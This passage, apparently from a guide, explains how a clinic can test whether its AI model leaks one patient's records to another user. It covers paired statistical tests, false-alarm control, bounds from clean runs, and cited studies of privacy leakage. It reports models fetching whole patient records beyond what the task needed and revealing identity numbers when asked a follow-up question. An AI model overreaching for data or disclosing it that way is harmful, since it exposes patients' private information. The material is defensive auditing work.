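The clinic should also plant a known leak, for example by adding 60 milliseconds to every reply about Nora from copy A, to check that the test can find it. Bounite and Iklassov planted an effect of three percentage points in their results. For one model, comparing single runs detected the effect 29.5% of the time, while averaging over six random tool orders for each system detected it in all 2,000 trials.

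### Is the difference real?

Suppose the assistant refuses a question 60 times out of 200 with copy A and 40 times out of 200 with copy B. The clinic can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the gap. It pools the 400 replies, splits them at random into two groups of 200 and compares the groups' refusal rates, then repeats this thousands of times. About 3% of the random splits will show a gap at least as large as the real one, so the real gap is fairly good evidence of a leak.

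The clinic should compare how often each kind of reply occurs with each copy, not count how often replies differ between the copies. If the assistant refuses 50% of the time with copy A and 60% with copy B, a reply with A and a reply with B will differ half the time. But so will two replies with A, so counting differences would miss the leak.

Testing many questions makes false alarms more likely. With 25 questions and four signals (wording, refusals, length and delay), the clinic makes 100 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an assistant with no leaks will appear to have five on average. A classifier with hundreds of features can also find a chance pattern in almost any set of replies.

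The clinic can solve this with a held-out set. It uses half of the replies to look for differences and train the classifier, then writes down the comparison that looks most promising. It makes only that comparison on the other half, so the chance of a false alarm is again 5%. If it tests five comparisons instead, it can use a 1% threshold for each. It must keep replies from the same conversation in the same half, or the classifier may recognise the conversation instead of the record.

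### What a clean run proves

Suppose the clinic tries 20 times to extract Nora's diagnosis and fails every time. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest leak rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts without a leak | Highest leak rate not ruled out |
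|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean attempts are therefore weak evidence, and even 299 may not be enough. At a leak rate of 1%, Paul would have a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts.

A paired test has similar limits. If the assistant refuses 40 times out of 200 with each copy, the true refusal rates could still differ by about eight percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 12,300 replies with each copy. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (2018) proves that a test for differential privacy needs at least as many samples as it takes to tell two neighbouring databases apart. If Paul can collect more replies than the clinic did, he may find a difference that it missed.

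These limits also apply only to the kinds of question that the clinic sampled. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, show how easily a sample can miss a leak. They trained two Qwen3 models to memorise invented secrets and refuse to reveal them. They then tried all 4,096 prompts that could be made by combining eight options for each of four parts, such as the requester's role and the form of the answer.

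Of 48 combinations of secret and model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases. Even if none of the 256 leaked, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. If a secret leaks on only one prompt, the auditor must try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding the leak.

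### Looking at what the assistant fetched

An operator can reach different conclusions about the same assistant depending on whether the test covers the data it requests, its replies, or its answers to follow-up questions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, gave ten models 1,182 routine tasks with invented records and no attacker. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to report two of a patient's blood test results. It could have requested just those two fields, but it requested the whole record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. Its reply contained only the test results, yet it gave the identity number when the researchers asked a follow-up question.

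The table shows how often five of the models revealed private data in the main reply, fetched private data that the task didn't require, and revealed private data when answering the follow-up question. The main-reply figures are sums of the relevant categories in the study's breakdown of outcomes.

| Model | Revealed in main reply | Fetched unnecessarily | Revealed on follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
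| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 28% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 29% | 47% |

Llama 3.3 70B fetched unnecessary private data more often than GPT-5.1 and revealed private data almost twice as often when asked. It looks slightly safer than GPT-5.1 if judged by its main replies.

The follow-up rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would get the data, because each question targeted a particular private item. They also include answers that revealed an item even though the researchers hadn't detected the model fetching it. This happened in 13% of cases on average.

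Alder House can check what its assistant fetches by reading the logs of what enters its context. If the software limits every lookup to the logged-in user, Nora's record should never appear in Paul's context. A single appearance proves a fault, even if no reply appears to leak anything. These logs won't reveal differences in response time, so the clinic still needs the paired test.

An operator can test whether a confidentiality label affects leaks by running the same cases with and without the label. The study didn't do this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed the private data on follow-up in 61% of the 44 cases where the data carried a label, compared with 51% of the other cases. The labelled cases also involved different records and tasks, so the labels may not have caused the difference.

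### Withholding a fact or failing to find it

A low leak rate can also mean that an assistant can't find the information. *MemArena* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) simulated 15 days of conversations among 50 people and gave each person an assistant with a memory of what that person had seen and heard. Other people then asked the assistants for facts, including some that the people asking weren't allowed to know. The researchers tested five open models, each with five ways of supplying the memories.

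The assistants gave 5,475 replies to people who should not have received the fact, and 4,202 of these (77%) did not reveal it. Counting all 4,202 as successes would be misleading, because only 0.7% of them were refusals on privacy grounds. Another 71.5% amounted to "don't know", and the rest gave a wrong fact or were beside the point.

In one setup, the models received exactly the conversations that contained the answer, and they revealed the fact in 75% to 99% of the cases where they should have withheld it. In the four more realistic setups, they did so in at most 19% of cases, but they also gave the fact to people who were entitled to it in at most 3% of cases, with one exception. An operator who saw only the low leak rate might then improve the assistant's search and cause a serious leak. Adding a label that said whether to allow or deny access didn't solve the problem, because models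 given the right conversations still revealed 71% to 99% of the facts they should have withheld. All five models were fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

If the lookup breaks and the assistant tells everyone that it can't find anything, it will pass the paired test even though it can't tell Nora when her appointment is. Alder House should therefore run the same questions from both Nora's own account and Ida's.

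### Stronger classifiers and longer conversations

Tschantz and colleagues prove that nobody can establish noninterference just by observing a system's inputs and outputs. However many tests an assistant passes, a system that leaks on the next question could have given the same replies. To rule out such a leak, the clinic has to examine the software and show that Nora's record can't affect what Paul receives.

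A clean result may also mean the classifier was too weak. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test that compares two sets of replies, for example by counting the positions where their text differs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) used this method to check whether a provider had secretly substituted a compressed version of a model. For smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate. The trained decoder used by Fairoze and colleagues found traces of private facts that a model reading the text had missed. The clinic should try several classifiers and train at least one on its own assistant's replies, but Paul might still have a better one.

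Testing single questions also reveals little about leaks in long conversations. The clinic can have another AI model question the assistant over many turns, as in the CMPL audit described earlier. In a paired version, the questioner would hold 200 conversations with each copy, and the classifier would read whole transcripts. Each conversation then counts as one observation, however many replies it contains, because later replies depend on earlier ones. This test costs much more, and its result depends on the questioner's skill.

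### Testing again after a change

A clean result applies only to the system tested, so the clinic should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the database software or the cache. It should also test under realistic server load. When Feng and Stiller sent prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of their 48 combinations went from no leaks to one.

The model's provider may also change something without telling the clinic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Two of the providers said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. So the clinic needs to test on a schedule as well as after its own updates.

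Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, even if nothing changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) combines the evidence from every check into a running score. While nothing has changed, the expected score never exceeds 1. If the clinic raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%, however many times it tests.
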